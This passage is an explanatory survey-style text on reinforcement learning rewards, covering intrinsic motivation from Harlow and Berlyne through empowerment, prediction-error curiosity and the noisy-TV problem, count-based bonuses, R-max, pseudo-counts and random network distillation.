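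If the potential returns to zero at the end, every failed attempt in the earlier example has a total of −0.2, whether it nearly succeeded or went wrong at once. A trainer that compares whole attempts then learns nothing from a task the model never completes. *Tev* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents, therefore deliberately gives up policy invariance and keeps the potential at the end, so an agent that completes part of the work keeps the reward for that part. The potential reaches 1 only when the finished work passes the task's final check, so any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one.

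This ordering of attempts is weaker than policy invariance. Suppose one policy always fails with a potential of 0.6, while another succeeds half the time and otherwise makes no progress. The second succeeds more often, but its average reward is only 0.5, so a learner that maximises the progress reward would choose the first, which never finishes the task.

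## What makes a reward intrinsic

Unlike a shaping reward, an intrinsic reward is meant to be useful before anyone has chosen a task. Computer scientists took this idea from psychology, where researchers had long asked why animals explore when they get nothing for it. Researchers still disagree about what separates an intrinsic reward from any other kind.

### Why animals explore

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on complicated mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward. He argued that they must have an intrinsic drive to manipulate things. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the first use of the term "intrinsically motivated" to this work.

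The monkeys' behaviour was a problem for Clark Hull's influential drive theory of motivation. Hull held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need creates a drive, and the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. Anything that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes rewarding too, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. For example, a dog that always hears a bell before dinner comes to find the bell rewarding. If Hull was right, the monkeys enjoyed the puzzles only because handling objects had previously led to something like food.

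Singh, Lewis and colleagues summarise the evidence against this explanation. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food, which makes it harder to defend Hull by arguing that the animals had learned this earlier in life. A secondary reinforcer also stops being rewarding unless the primary reward keeps following it, while the chance to explore remains rewarding even when no primary reward follows. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity, wrote that it seemed "less and less likely" that exploration derived from hunger, thirst and similar drives.

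Exploration can still help an animal survive, for example by letting it learn where to find food and how to escape. The dispute was over whether each animal learns during its life that exploring is useful, or is motivated to explore from the start. Most of the evidence favours innate motivation.

Some psychologists responded by adding new drives to Hull's list, such as a drive to explore. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) recounts Robert White's 1959 objection that exploration does not work like hunger. Hunger is a response to a disturbance in the body and ends when the animal has eaten, but animals explore even when there is no disturbance to correct. Other psychologists proposed that people act to reduce uncertainty, but people also seek it out, for example by reading detective novels. Berlyne thought the most rewarding situations were moderately novel,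 between familiar and completely strange. White emphasised competence, the ability to have an effect on one's surroundings. Many of the intrinsic rewards that computer scientists later defined are versions of Berlyne's or White's idea.

### Inside or outside the agent

One simple distinction is that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic rewards from inside. This fits the clearest cases. A prize or a salary comes from someone else, while the pleasure of solving a puzzle comes from within. The distinction also seems to fit the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment sends the agent its reward.

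But the "environment" in that diagram includes everything except the part that learns and decides. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek (2005) point out that an animal's own brain produces its reward signals, so they divide the environment into an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which includes the body and the process that calculates the reward. A pat on the head becomes a reward only once the brain has registered it and produced a signal. In this sense, they write, "all reward is intrinsic", so we cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward by where the signal is produced.

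Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards also can't be distinguished by whether their information comes from inside or outside the agent, because both kinds combine the two. Barto, Singh and Lewis note in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the reward from food depends on the food and on how hungry the animal is. A reward for curiosity likewise depends on an event in the world and on how well the agent could predict it.

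Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of children doing their homework. One child works to avoid punishment by its parents, so its motivation is external and extrinsic. Another works because it dreams of a certain job and believes that homework will help. This reason comes from the child's own mind, but the homework is a means to an end, so the motivation is internal and extrinsic. A third child works because it enjoys the mathematics, so its motivation is intrinsic. If "intrinsic" meant "internal", the child who dreams of a job would also count as intrinsically motivated.

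### Built in or learned

Hull's theory suggests another way to distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards, by treating extrinsic rewards as primary and intrinsic rewards as secondary. Many interests seem to develop this way. Someone may start collecting coins for their value and later enjoy the collecting itself.

This distinction has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, where the reward function supplies the primary rewards and the learned value function supplies the secondary ones. In the ten-state chain, the agent receives no reward for entering state 9, but after it has reached the goal a few times, state 9 has a high value because it predicts the reward.

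Such a value fades once the reward is removed. Suppose the estimate for the final advance is 1, the step size is 0.5, and the designer removes the reward at the goal. The estimate falls to 0.5 after one visit and to about 0.03 after five. If curiosity were a secondary reward, it should fade too when exploration stops leading to food, and it should not appear in a newborn that has learned no values. Evidence from animals and children contradicts both predictions.

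Singh, Lewis and colleagues therefore treat intrinsic rewards as primary rewards that the agent has from the start. An intrinsic reward can then produce secondary rewards. If an agent receives a reward for seeing new things, a corridor that leads to new rooms will acquire value, just as a corridor that leads to food does. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

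### One problem or many

Barto and Şimşek distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards by their purpose. An extrinsic reward function is designed for a specific problem, such as winning at backgammon or dispatching elevators, while an intrinsic one is designed to make learning easier across a wide class of problems. A reward for winning at backgammon would not help an agent learn to dispatch elevators, but a reward for discovering what its actions do could help it learn either task.

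This criterion helps with reward design because it separates rewards the designer can reuse from those that need new knowledge for each task. For example, a reward for entering unfamiliar squares works unchanged in a new maze, but a shaping reward has to be rewritten when the exit moves.

However, the criterion also covers rewards that hardly anyone would call intrinsic. Almost every mobile robot needs a charged battery, whatever its task, so a reward for keeping the battery charged would help with a very wide class of problems. Designers have built such rewards on Hull's model. They monitor variables such as fuel and temperature and reward the agent when these return to a safe range. The corresponding motivation in animals is hunger, the standard example of an extrinsic motivation.

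### The playroom

Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea of a general-purpose reward in a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two movable blocks and a toy monkey. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker, which it could move around the room. When both the eye and the hand were on an object, the agent could also use it, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker.

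Pressing the blue block turned music on and pressing the red one turned it off, but both blocks looked grey in the dark. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. To make it cry out, an agent starting in the dark had to turn on the light, find and press the blue block, turn the light off again, and ring the bell by kicking the ball into it, which took 14 actions.

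Singh, Barto and Chentanez programmed the agent to treat changes in light and sound as salient, or worth noticing. The first time a salient event occurred, the agent began to learn a skill for making it happen again. Each skill was an "option", a small policy with its own starting and stopping conditions, which the agent could later choose as a single action. The agent also learned a model of each skill to predict where it would lead from each state.

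The intrinsic reward for a salient event depended on how well the model of the corresponding skill had predicted it:

rⁱ = τ[1 − P(s' | s)]

Here P(s' | s) is the model's prediction that the skill leads from the previous state s to the new state s', and τ sets the size of the reward. When the light first comes on, P is 0 and the agent receives the full τ. Once P has risen to 0.9, the same event gives only 0.1τ. This intrinsic reward affected what the agent chose to practise, but the agent learned each skill separately, and success at a skill meant reaching its event.

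The agent learned the easiest skills first. It turned the light on and off many times until the reward shrank, then moved on to other events. Singh, Barto and Chentanez describe this as getting "bored". The agent kept using the switch afterwards because it needed light to find the blue block. It learned the harder skills quickly once it had the simpler ones to build on, and received only a few intrinsic rewards for the monkey's cry before learning how to produce it.

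In another experiment, Singh, Barto and Chentanez added an extrinsic reward that was given whenever the monkey cried out. They compared an agent that had only this reward with one that also had the intrinsic reward and the skills. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the second agent needed clearly fewer steps between extrinsic rewards.

In this comparison, only the agent with the intrinsic reward had skills, so either could have produced the gain. A year later, Barto and Şimşek tested the two separately by adding an agent that learned skills but received no intrinsic reward. The skills helped greatly, but adding the intrinsic reward did not improve performance, and weighting it heavily made learning worse. Most or all of the original gain therefore seems to have come from the skills. The agent could learn these without an intrinsic reward because it updated every skill from whatever it was doing.

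Barto and Şimşek found two reasons for the disappointing result. The intrinsic reward had little influence except very close to the event that produced it, and the agent continued to value actions long after the intrinsic reward for them had disappeared. The second problem is a general one with rewards that fade, because the agent lowers its estimate of an action's value only when it tries the action again. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, an estimate takes 22 unrewarded repetitions to fall to a tenth of its value.

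They then tried replacing the reward for prediction errors with one for improvement in the skills. The new reward was the change in the model's predictions of how quickly and reliably each skill would reach its event. If the prediction from some state rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent receives 0.2, and if it stays at 0.9, the agent receives nothing. Without discounting, these rewards telescope like potential-based ones, so the total for each starting state and event cannot exceed 1, however long the agent practises.

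In a simpler playroom where the only skill was turning on the music, this reward helped early in training but distracted the agent later. Even a reward with a limited total can do harm if the agent collects it at the wrong time. Barto and Şimşek argue that a single task is the wrong test, because intrinsic rewards are meant to build skills for many future tasks. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments measured only the one task.

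The playroom also shows how knowledge of a task can enter a supposedly general reward. Singh, Barto and Chentanez intended changes in light and sound to be useful in many environments. But the steps towards making the monkey cry were also changes in light and sound, so the list of salient events included almost all the subgoals. If the agent had treated the positions of the blocks as salient, it could have spent its time pushing them around and learned little that helped with the monkey.

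### What the reward compares

Oudeyer and Kaplan define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, not on what the stimuli mean. Berlyne had already grouped novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as "collative variables" because they all depend on such comparisons. A stimulus is novel only relative to earlier ones and surprising only relative to what the observer expected.

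For a robot, this means that the reward is calculated from the sensor readings as numbers, regardless of what they measure. If someone swapped the cables of the thermometer and the battery gauge, a reward for surprising readings would work the same way, but a reward for a full battery would not, because it has to use the battery's reading. The definition therefore excludes hunger and its robotic equivalents, which count as intrinsic under the test of usefulness across many problems.

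Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, had already proposed a typology of computational approaches, and the later paper divides them into three classes:

- Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what it then sensed. A robot might receive a reward when its arm moves in a way it did not expect.
- Competence-based rewards compare a goal that the agent has set for itself with what it achieves. The robot might choose a position for its hand and receive a reward that depends on how close it gets.
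- Morphological rewards compare sensor and motor signals directly, without using anything the agent has learned over the long term. The robot might receive a reward whenever two of its sensors change together.

Knowledge-based and competence-based rewards usually change as the agent learns, so the same event can earn a large reward at first and a small one later. Morphological rewards usually stay the same. In the playroom, the reward for events that the skill models failed to predict is knowledge-based. The reward for improving a skill is closer to competence-based, although the designers, not the agent, chose which events could become goals.

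The definition has a loophole because it lets the designer choose which sensors the reward uses. For example, a designer could pick only the battery gauge and reward the robot when the current reading is close to earlier ones. The formula only compares present and past signals and does not refer to energy. But if the robot starts with a full battery, it has a reason to keep the battery full, much as an animal has a reason to eat. The choice of light and sound in the playroom is a milder case. A formula that does not depend on what its inputs mean is therefore not enough to make a reward intrinsic if the designer selects those inputs with a purpose in mind.

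A reward is called intrinsic because of where it comes from and what it responds to. This does not make it safer to add to a task reward, because the agent still learns from the sum of the two. Barto and Şimşek write that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem" the agent is trying to solve.

### Empowerment, a reward without curiosity

An agent can have intrinsic motivation without curiosity, although the two are often treated as the same thing. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a measure that would be useful to any agent in any environment, so that designers would not have to write a new one for each task. They noticed that many specific goals involve having more options, which leaves an agent better off even if it has not decided what to do. Money gives a person more options, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and Othello players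 do better, other things being equal, when they have more available moves.

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel, with the agent's next n actions as the message sent and its sensor reading n steps later as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information about the actions that could show up in the reading:

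E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S')

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, S' is the later reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the sequence from state s. The mutual information I is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(Aⁿ; S') = H(S') − H(S' | Aⁿ)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In a deterministic world where the agent senses the full state, the actions fix the result, so the remaining uncertainty is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S'). *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof of what this value is. The entropy of a set of outcomes is highest when all are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one action sequence for each state it can reach and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. Therefore

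E(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps)

An agent that can reach four states has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent in a trap, where every action leaves it in the same place, has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, no matter how many actions it can try.

The maximum matters because different actions can have the same result. Suppose an agent in the corner of a room can stay still or try to move in any of four directions, two of which are blocked by walls. Three of its five actions leave it where it is, so if it chooses uniformly among all five, the entropy of its next position is about 1.37 bits. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because it can reach three squares.

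In a noisy world, the formula counts only effects the agent can control. If each of two buttons rolls the same fair die, the result has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, but knowing which button the agent pressed does not help predict the roll, so empowerment is zero. If one button leaves a light on 90% of the time and the other leaves it off 90% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If both buttons always worked, it would be 1 bit.

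*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) calculates empowerment in grid worlds. On an infinite empty grid, an agent that can stay still or move one square at a time can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 squares. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

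They also calculated five-step empowerment in a maze of 100 squares. It ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Squares with high empowerment over several steps tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that maximised empowerment would move to a central position.

Empowerment can also lead to behaviour that looks like solving a task. In *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), an agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged to it. Its only measure of success was empowerment, and it had no instruction to keep the pole upright. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) lists pole balancing among the problems empowerment had successfully addressed.

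Empowerment works against the task when the goal offers few options. In the ten-state chain, an agent in any of the first nine states can reach two states in one step, so each has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. The goal has an empowerment of 0 because the attempt ends there and the agent can influence nothing more. Over a longer horizon of n steps, for n up to nine, each of the first nine states has an empowerment of log₂(n + 1), and the goal still has 0. An agent that maximised only empowerment would have no reason to move along the chain and would avoid the goal. Salge and colleagues note that such an agent will not seek out a desired state that is not highly empowered.

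Empowerment is intrinsic by most of the proposed criteria. It does not refer to a task, the agent can have it from the start, and its formula does not depend on what the sensors measure. But Salge and colleagues state that it is not designed for exploration. It identifies good states once the agent knows how its actions work nearby. An agent that already has high empowerment where it is has no reason to look further, even if much of the world remains unknown. For example, an agent at a crossroads with many familiar routes may stay there and never open a door to a place it has not seen, though a curious agent would.

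A state's empowerment also does not fade with repeated visits if the environment's rules stay the same, so a designer who knew the rules could calculate the values in advance and store them in a table. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that adopts Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, describes extrinsic reward as the output of a fixed function of the environment that the agent does not know. By that description, an agent that received its empowerment values from the designer's table would be receiving an extrinsic reward.

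## Curiosity and novelty as rewards

Curiosity, unlike empowerment, rewards an agent for finding out something new. Computer scientists have mainly used four signals for this: how wrong the agent's predictions are, how quickly those predictions improve, how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world, and how rarely the agent has tried something. These signals lead to similar behaviour in a predictable world, but to very different behaviour when part of the world is random.

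### Four signals and three screens

Suppose a robot can look at any of three screens, and before each look it predicts the number the screen will show. The first screen is blank, which counts as 0, and the robot already expects this. The second shows a pattern that the robot gradually learns, so its prediction error halves with each look. The third shows 0 or 1 depending on the flip of a fair coin.

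A prediction-error reward is the squared difference between the observation x and the prediction x̂:

r = (x − x̂)²

A learning-progress reward is the amount by which the robot's average error e on that screen has fallen since the previous look:

rₜ = eₜ₋₁ − eₜ

The best prediction for the coin is 0.5. It misses by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the squared error is 0.25 every time.

| Look | Blank: error | Pattern: error | Pattern: progress | Coin: error | Coin: progress |
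|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

Information gain compares the agent's model before and after an observation. If p(x) is the probability the model gave to outcome x beforehand, and p'(x) the probability it gives afterwards, a common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

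r = Σ p'(x) ln [p'(x)/p(x)]

This is zero if the observation changes nothing. For the coin, it is positive while the robot is still estimating the odds and shrinks as the estimate settles.

A count bonus ignores what the screen shows. It depends only on the number of times n that the robot has looked:

r = β/√n

The designer chooses β. The bonus is β the first time the robot looks, β/2 the fourth time and β/10 the hundredth time. It is the only one of the four bonuses that rewards the robot for looking at the blank screen.

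### Prediction error and the noisy TV

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction errors, an idea he looks back on in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005). A neural network predicted the agent's next inputs and rewards from its whole history, and the part of the agent that chose actions received a reward proportional to the network's error. This led the agent to situations the network predicted badly. As the network's predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the agent got "bored" and moved on.

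The scheme works for the pattern but fails for the coin. An agent that always chose the screen with the larger expected error would look at the pattern two or three times, until its error was no larger than the coin's 0.25, and then watch the coin forever and never finish learning the pattern. The errors on the pattern add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 over unlimited looks, and the coin gives the same total after eight.

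The curiosity reward from watching the coin can also outweigh the reward for a task. With γ = 0.99, watching forever gives a discounted return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. If the agent could instead collect a task reward of 1 that ends the attempt, it would do better to keep watching whenever the designer gave curiosity more than 0.04 times the weight of the task reward.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that stops exploring a maze to watch a television showing random images. Schmidhuber notes that errors can also stay high on content that isn't random, because the predictor is too weak to learn it. He writes that his original scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

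An agent can keep earning reward from random events even after it has learned their odds. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a reward for surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. The expected surprise equals the entropy of the agent's forecast, so an agent that knows a coin is fair still expects 1 bit per flip, and a display that picks one of 100 images at random gives 6.64 bits per image. The reward in the simulated playroom also persists. If a skill produces its event half the time, the agent's prediction settles at 0.5, and each success still earns half of the original reward.

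### Rewarding improvement

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) replaced the reward for prediction errors with a reward for improving predictions, so that the agent would not waste time on parts of the world it already predicts well or has little hope of predicting better.

Improvement is hard to measure. Suppose the robot moves its prediction for the coin a tenth of the way towards each result. If it predicts 0.5 and sees 1, its prediction rises to 0.55, and its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. This apparent progress is only an adjustment to a result that doesn't help it predict the next one. Rewarding this kind of improvement would keep the robot at the coin, just as rewarding prediction error does.

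Schmidhuber avoided this with a separate "confidence" module that learned how large the predictor's error usually was in each situation. After each step, the module updated its estimate, and the agent received the fall in estimated error as a reward, on top of any task reward. Once the estimate for the coin has settled, its rises and falls roughly cancel, so these rewards average about zero. The agent used Q-learning to learn which actions led to progress.

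Schmidhuber tested the curious agent in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose responses to the agent were partly random and partly fixed, and measured how well it predicted the fixed responses. The prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve.

*The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, used learning progress to reward a real robot, whose sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly. If the reward simply compared the robot's latest prediction errors with its earlier ones, whatever it was doing, the robot would keep switching between activities, because a switch can lower its error without any learning. For example, its error drops from 0.25 to 0 when it turns from the coin to the blank screen.

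Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore compares like with like. It divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, and splits a region in two once it holds a set number of examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. Learning progress in a region is

(average error some time ago) − (average error now)

In a typical setting, each average covers about 25 predictions, and the two averages are 15 predictions apart. If each screen had its own region, the coin's average would stay at 0.25 and the robot would measure no progress there. Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to chance but also slow. It needs about 40 predictions, so a robot that learns something in four looks may receive most of the reward after it has finished learning.

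The experiment put a robotic dog on a baby's play mat, with toys it could bite or bash. The robot chose the action it expected to bring the most learning progress on the next step, without planning further ahead. Its activities became more complex over time, in a sequence that nobody had programmed. It avoided situations that were too predictable or too unpredictable, much as Berlyne had proposed that animals do. Because the robot had no task, the experiment is evidence that learning progress can organise a robot's behaviour, but not that it helps a robot perform any particular task.

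### Information gain

The robot can also measure directly how much it has learned about the world's probabilities. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, treated each action as an experiment and rewarded the agent for the change in its estimates. The agent counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and used these frequencies as its estimated probabilities. The simplest of their three rewards adds up the changes:

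D = Σ |p'(x) − p(x)|

The other two use the change in entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

After the agent has flipped a fair coin n times, D averages 1/(n + 1) on the next flip, which is about 0.09 after ten flips and 0.01 after a hundred. Over 1,000 flips the agent collects about 6.5 in total, compared with 250 when the reward is prediction error. The coin therefore attracts the agent at first, while there is something to learn about its odds, but less and less as the reward shrinks.

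The Kullback-Leibler reward falls roughly as 1/n², faster than the 1/n rate that Storck and colleagues state for all three rewards. If a coin has come up heads exactly half the time, this reward for the next flip is about 0.004 after ten flips and 0.00005 after a hundred. The choice of formula matters when the agent weighs this reward against another.

They tested the idea in a world of ten states with ten actions each. In states 1 to 9, one action moved the agent to the next state and the other nine left it where it was. In state 10, every action sent it to a random state, so only this state had transition probabilities to estimate. An agent that acts at random spends one step in 46 there on average, while an agent that always heads straight for state 10 spends one in 5.5. The table shows the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, so lower is better.

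| Steps | Random exploration | Reward for change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

The curious agent performed much worse at first, partly because it earned no reward for discovering that an action always leads to the same state. The formula sets the reward for the first try to zero, and after that try the agent's estimate is 1 and never changes, so later tries earn nothing either. The agent therefore had to reach state 10 by chance before it had any reward to pursue.

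In a similar world of 100 states and 100 actions, the agent had to learn a model whose entropy was close to the true value of 460.5. Random exploration took 1.6 billion steps to reach 459, while the curious agent took 26 million. Random exploration is a weak baseline, and Storck and colleagues wanted comparisons with stronger ones. They also mention experiments in which curiosity helped the agent collect a task reward in one environment and slowed it down in another.

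### Bonuses for what the agent has neglected

Counting is simpler than modelling. In 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced a bonus that depends on time instead of the number of visits. His agents belonged to a family called Dyna, which learn a model of the world and use it to practise between real steps. The version he called Dyna-Q+ added to each reward

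κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ sets the size of the bonus. With κ = 0.001, an action the agent has ignored for 100 steps has a bonus of 0.01, and after 10,000 steps the bonus is 0.1. Because the agent also received the bonus in its imagined practice, it could plan a trip to a distant action it had not tried for a long time.

Sutton tested this in mazes that changed. In one, the agent had 1,000 steps to learn a short path before Sutton blocked it and opened a longer one. The Q-learning versions of Dyna found the new path after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus. In the other maze, he left the old path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with the bonus found it. The others had a path that still worked and no reason, from their experience, to look for a better one.

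The bonus makes the agent keep retrying actions it has already found to be bad. As a result, Dyna-Q+ collected slightly less reward than the agent without the bonus before the shortcut opened. Sutton expected Dyna-Q+ to do worse in the long run in any world that never changes, and suggested adjusting κ to how changeable the world is.

A bonus of β/√n suits an environment that doesn't change, since it shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. It uses a square root because the average of n noisy measurements typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus is roughly how far off the agent's estimate could be.

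Adding this margin to every estimate is called optimism under uncertainty. Suppose action A has given an average of 0.6 over 100 tries, B has given 0.4 over four tries, and β = 1. With the bonus, A scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent tries B. If B is better, the agent gains. If B's average stays at 0.4, its score drops below 0.7 after eight more tries, and the agent goes back to A. An agent that overestimates an action tries it and corrects the estimate, but one that underestimates an action may never try it again. Koenig and Simmons's agents explored for the same reason, because their initial estimates of zero were optimistic when every step lost 1.

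A perfectly rational agent would need no exploration bonus, because it would calculate how much each piece of information was worth to its future decisions and explore accordingly. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski point out that this calculation is intractable in general. They derive exploration bonuses that approximate it, and compare their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

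### What counting guarantees

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, uses optimism to explore worlds with a finite number of states and actions. It treats every state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times, and the agent plans as if an unknown pair led to the highest possible reward forever. The agent therefore either collects a near-optimal reward or heads for an unknown pair, which it can do only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the agent's average reward comes close to the best possible in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and with the time a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward.

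In the ten-state chain, every action always has the same result, so R-max can learn that result from one try and reach the goal in at most 54 steps. Potential-based shaping has the same limit when each state's potential is its true value. R-max doesn't need to know those values, but it must plan with a model of the whole chain. With 20 states, the limit is 209 steps, while acting at random takes more than a million.

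Strehl and Littman (2008) proved a similar guarantee for MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. It replaces the sharp line between known and unknown with the gradual bonus β/√n, added to the estimated reward in the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s' | s, a) max Q(s', a')

Here r̂ and P̂ are the agent's estimates from experience. With high probability, the agent follows a policy within ε of the optimum on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with S states and A actions, that number is

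S²A / [ε³(1 − γ)⁶]

For the ten-state chain with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to 200 billion steps. The guarantee is valuable because it rules out exponential growth, but it gives little indication of how long learning takes in practice.

This result depends on the bonus fading, which lets the agent settle down. Yuan considers the fading a weakness, arguing that novelty and prediction-error rewards both vanish during training and so cannot keep an agent exploring. This matters most in worlds too large to explore before the bonus fades. For example, an agent may use up the novelty around its starting point and then have no reason to cross that area to reach what lies beyond.

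### When no state repeats

Counting fails when the agent never sees the same thing twice. In an Atari game, a moving enemy or a changing score makes almost every image new. Each new image has a count of one and earns the same bonus β, so the bonus no longer steers the agent toward less familiar images.

Bellemare and colleagues (2016) answered this with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ' its probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model simply counted, an image seen N times in a total of M would have

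ρ = N/M and ρ' = (N + 1)/(M + 1)

Solving these equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ')/(ρ' − ρ)

For an image seen 9 times out of 90, ρ is 0.1 and ρ' is 10/91, and the formula returns 9. The formula also works for a model that generalises. A new image that resembles many earlier ones might have a ρ of 0.001 that rises to 0.0012, which gives a pseudo-count of about 5 and a bonus of 0.45β. An image unlike any earlier one has a tiny ρ that rises by a large proportion, so its pseudo-count is near zero and its bonus is large.

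"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (Bellemare et al., 2016) tested a bonus for reaching rarely seen states on the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must collect keys and avoid enemies in a pyramid with 24 rooms on its first level. After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus had explored 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it.

Pseudo-counts are only as good as the model's measure of similarity, and an agent that uses them can still be drawn to noise. Suppose a display picks one of 100 images at random, and the agent counts each image separately. Over n looks, the bonuses for a single unchanging image would add up to about 2β√n. With 100 images, each gets about a hundredth of the looks, and the total is about ten times as large. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves a similar result for a pseudo-count bonus. Its agent can inspect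 something informative or keep an ever-changing display running, and over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Unlike prediction error on the coin, the bonus eventually fades if the set of images is limited, but it may not fade within any realistic amount of training if every frame shows fresh noise.

### Curiosity with neural networks

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant noise out of the prediction error. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module turns each image into a short list of features. It learns these features by using those of two successive images to predict which action the agent took in between. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help predict the action, so the features can omit them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones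 and the action, and its error is the reward.

They tested this in the shooting game Doom, on a nine-room map where the game gave a reward only for reaching an object in one room. When the agent started far away, a standard learner never found the object, and neither did one rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels. The agent with learned features found it in two thirds of the runs. It still worked when they replaced 40% of the image with random noise. In Super Mario Bros., it got through about 30% of the first level with no reward from the game.

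The features protect the agent only from noise it cannot influence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that switched it to a random channel. Because pressing the button changed the image, the features had to record the image, but the agent still could not predict the new channel, and the television drastically slowed learning.

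Most of that study used curiosity as the only reward, in 54 environments. Agents with learned features outscored random play in about 75% of the Atari games. Even agents with fixed features from an untrained, random network did so in about 70%. Burda and colleagues did not tell the agent when a life ended, because that signal might have made avoiding death a task in itself. Curious agents learned to stay alive anyway, because dying usually sent them back to a familiar start. They succeeded partly because game designers reward good play with new scenes, so novelty and score tend to go together. This need not be true in a warehouse or an office.

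In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and a partly different group of colleagues removed the need to predict the future. They took a network f with random weights that never changed, and trained another network f̂ to reproduce its output. The reward for an image x is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

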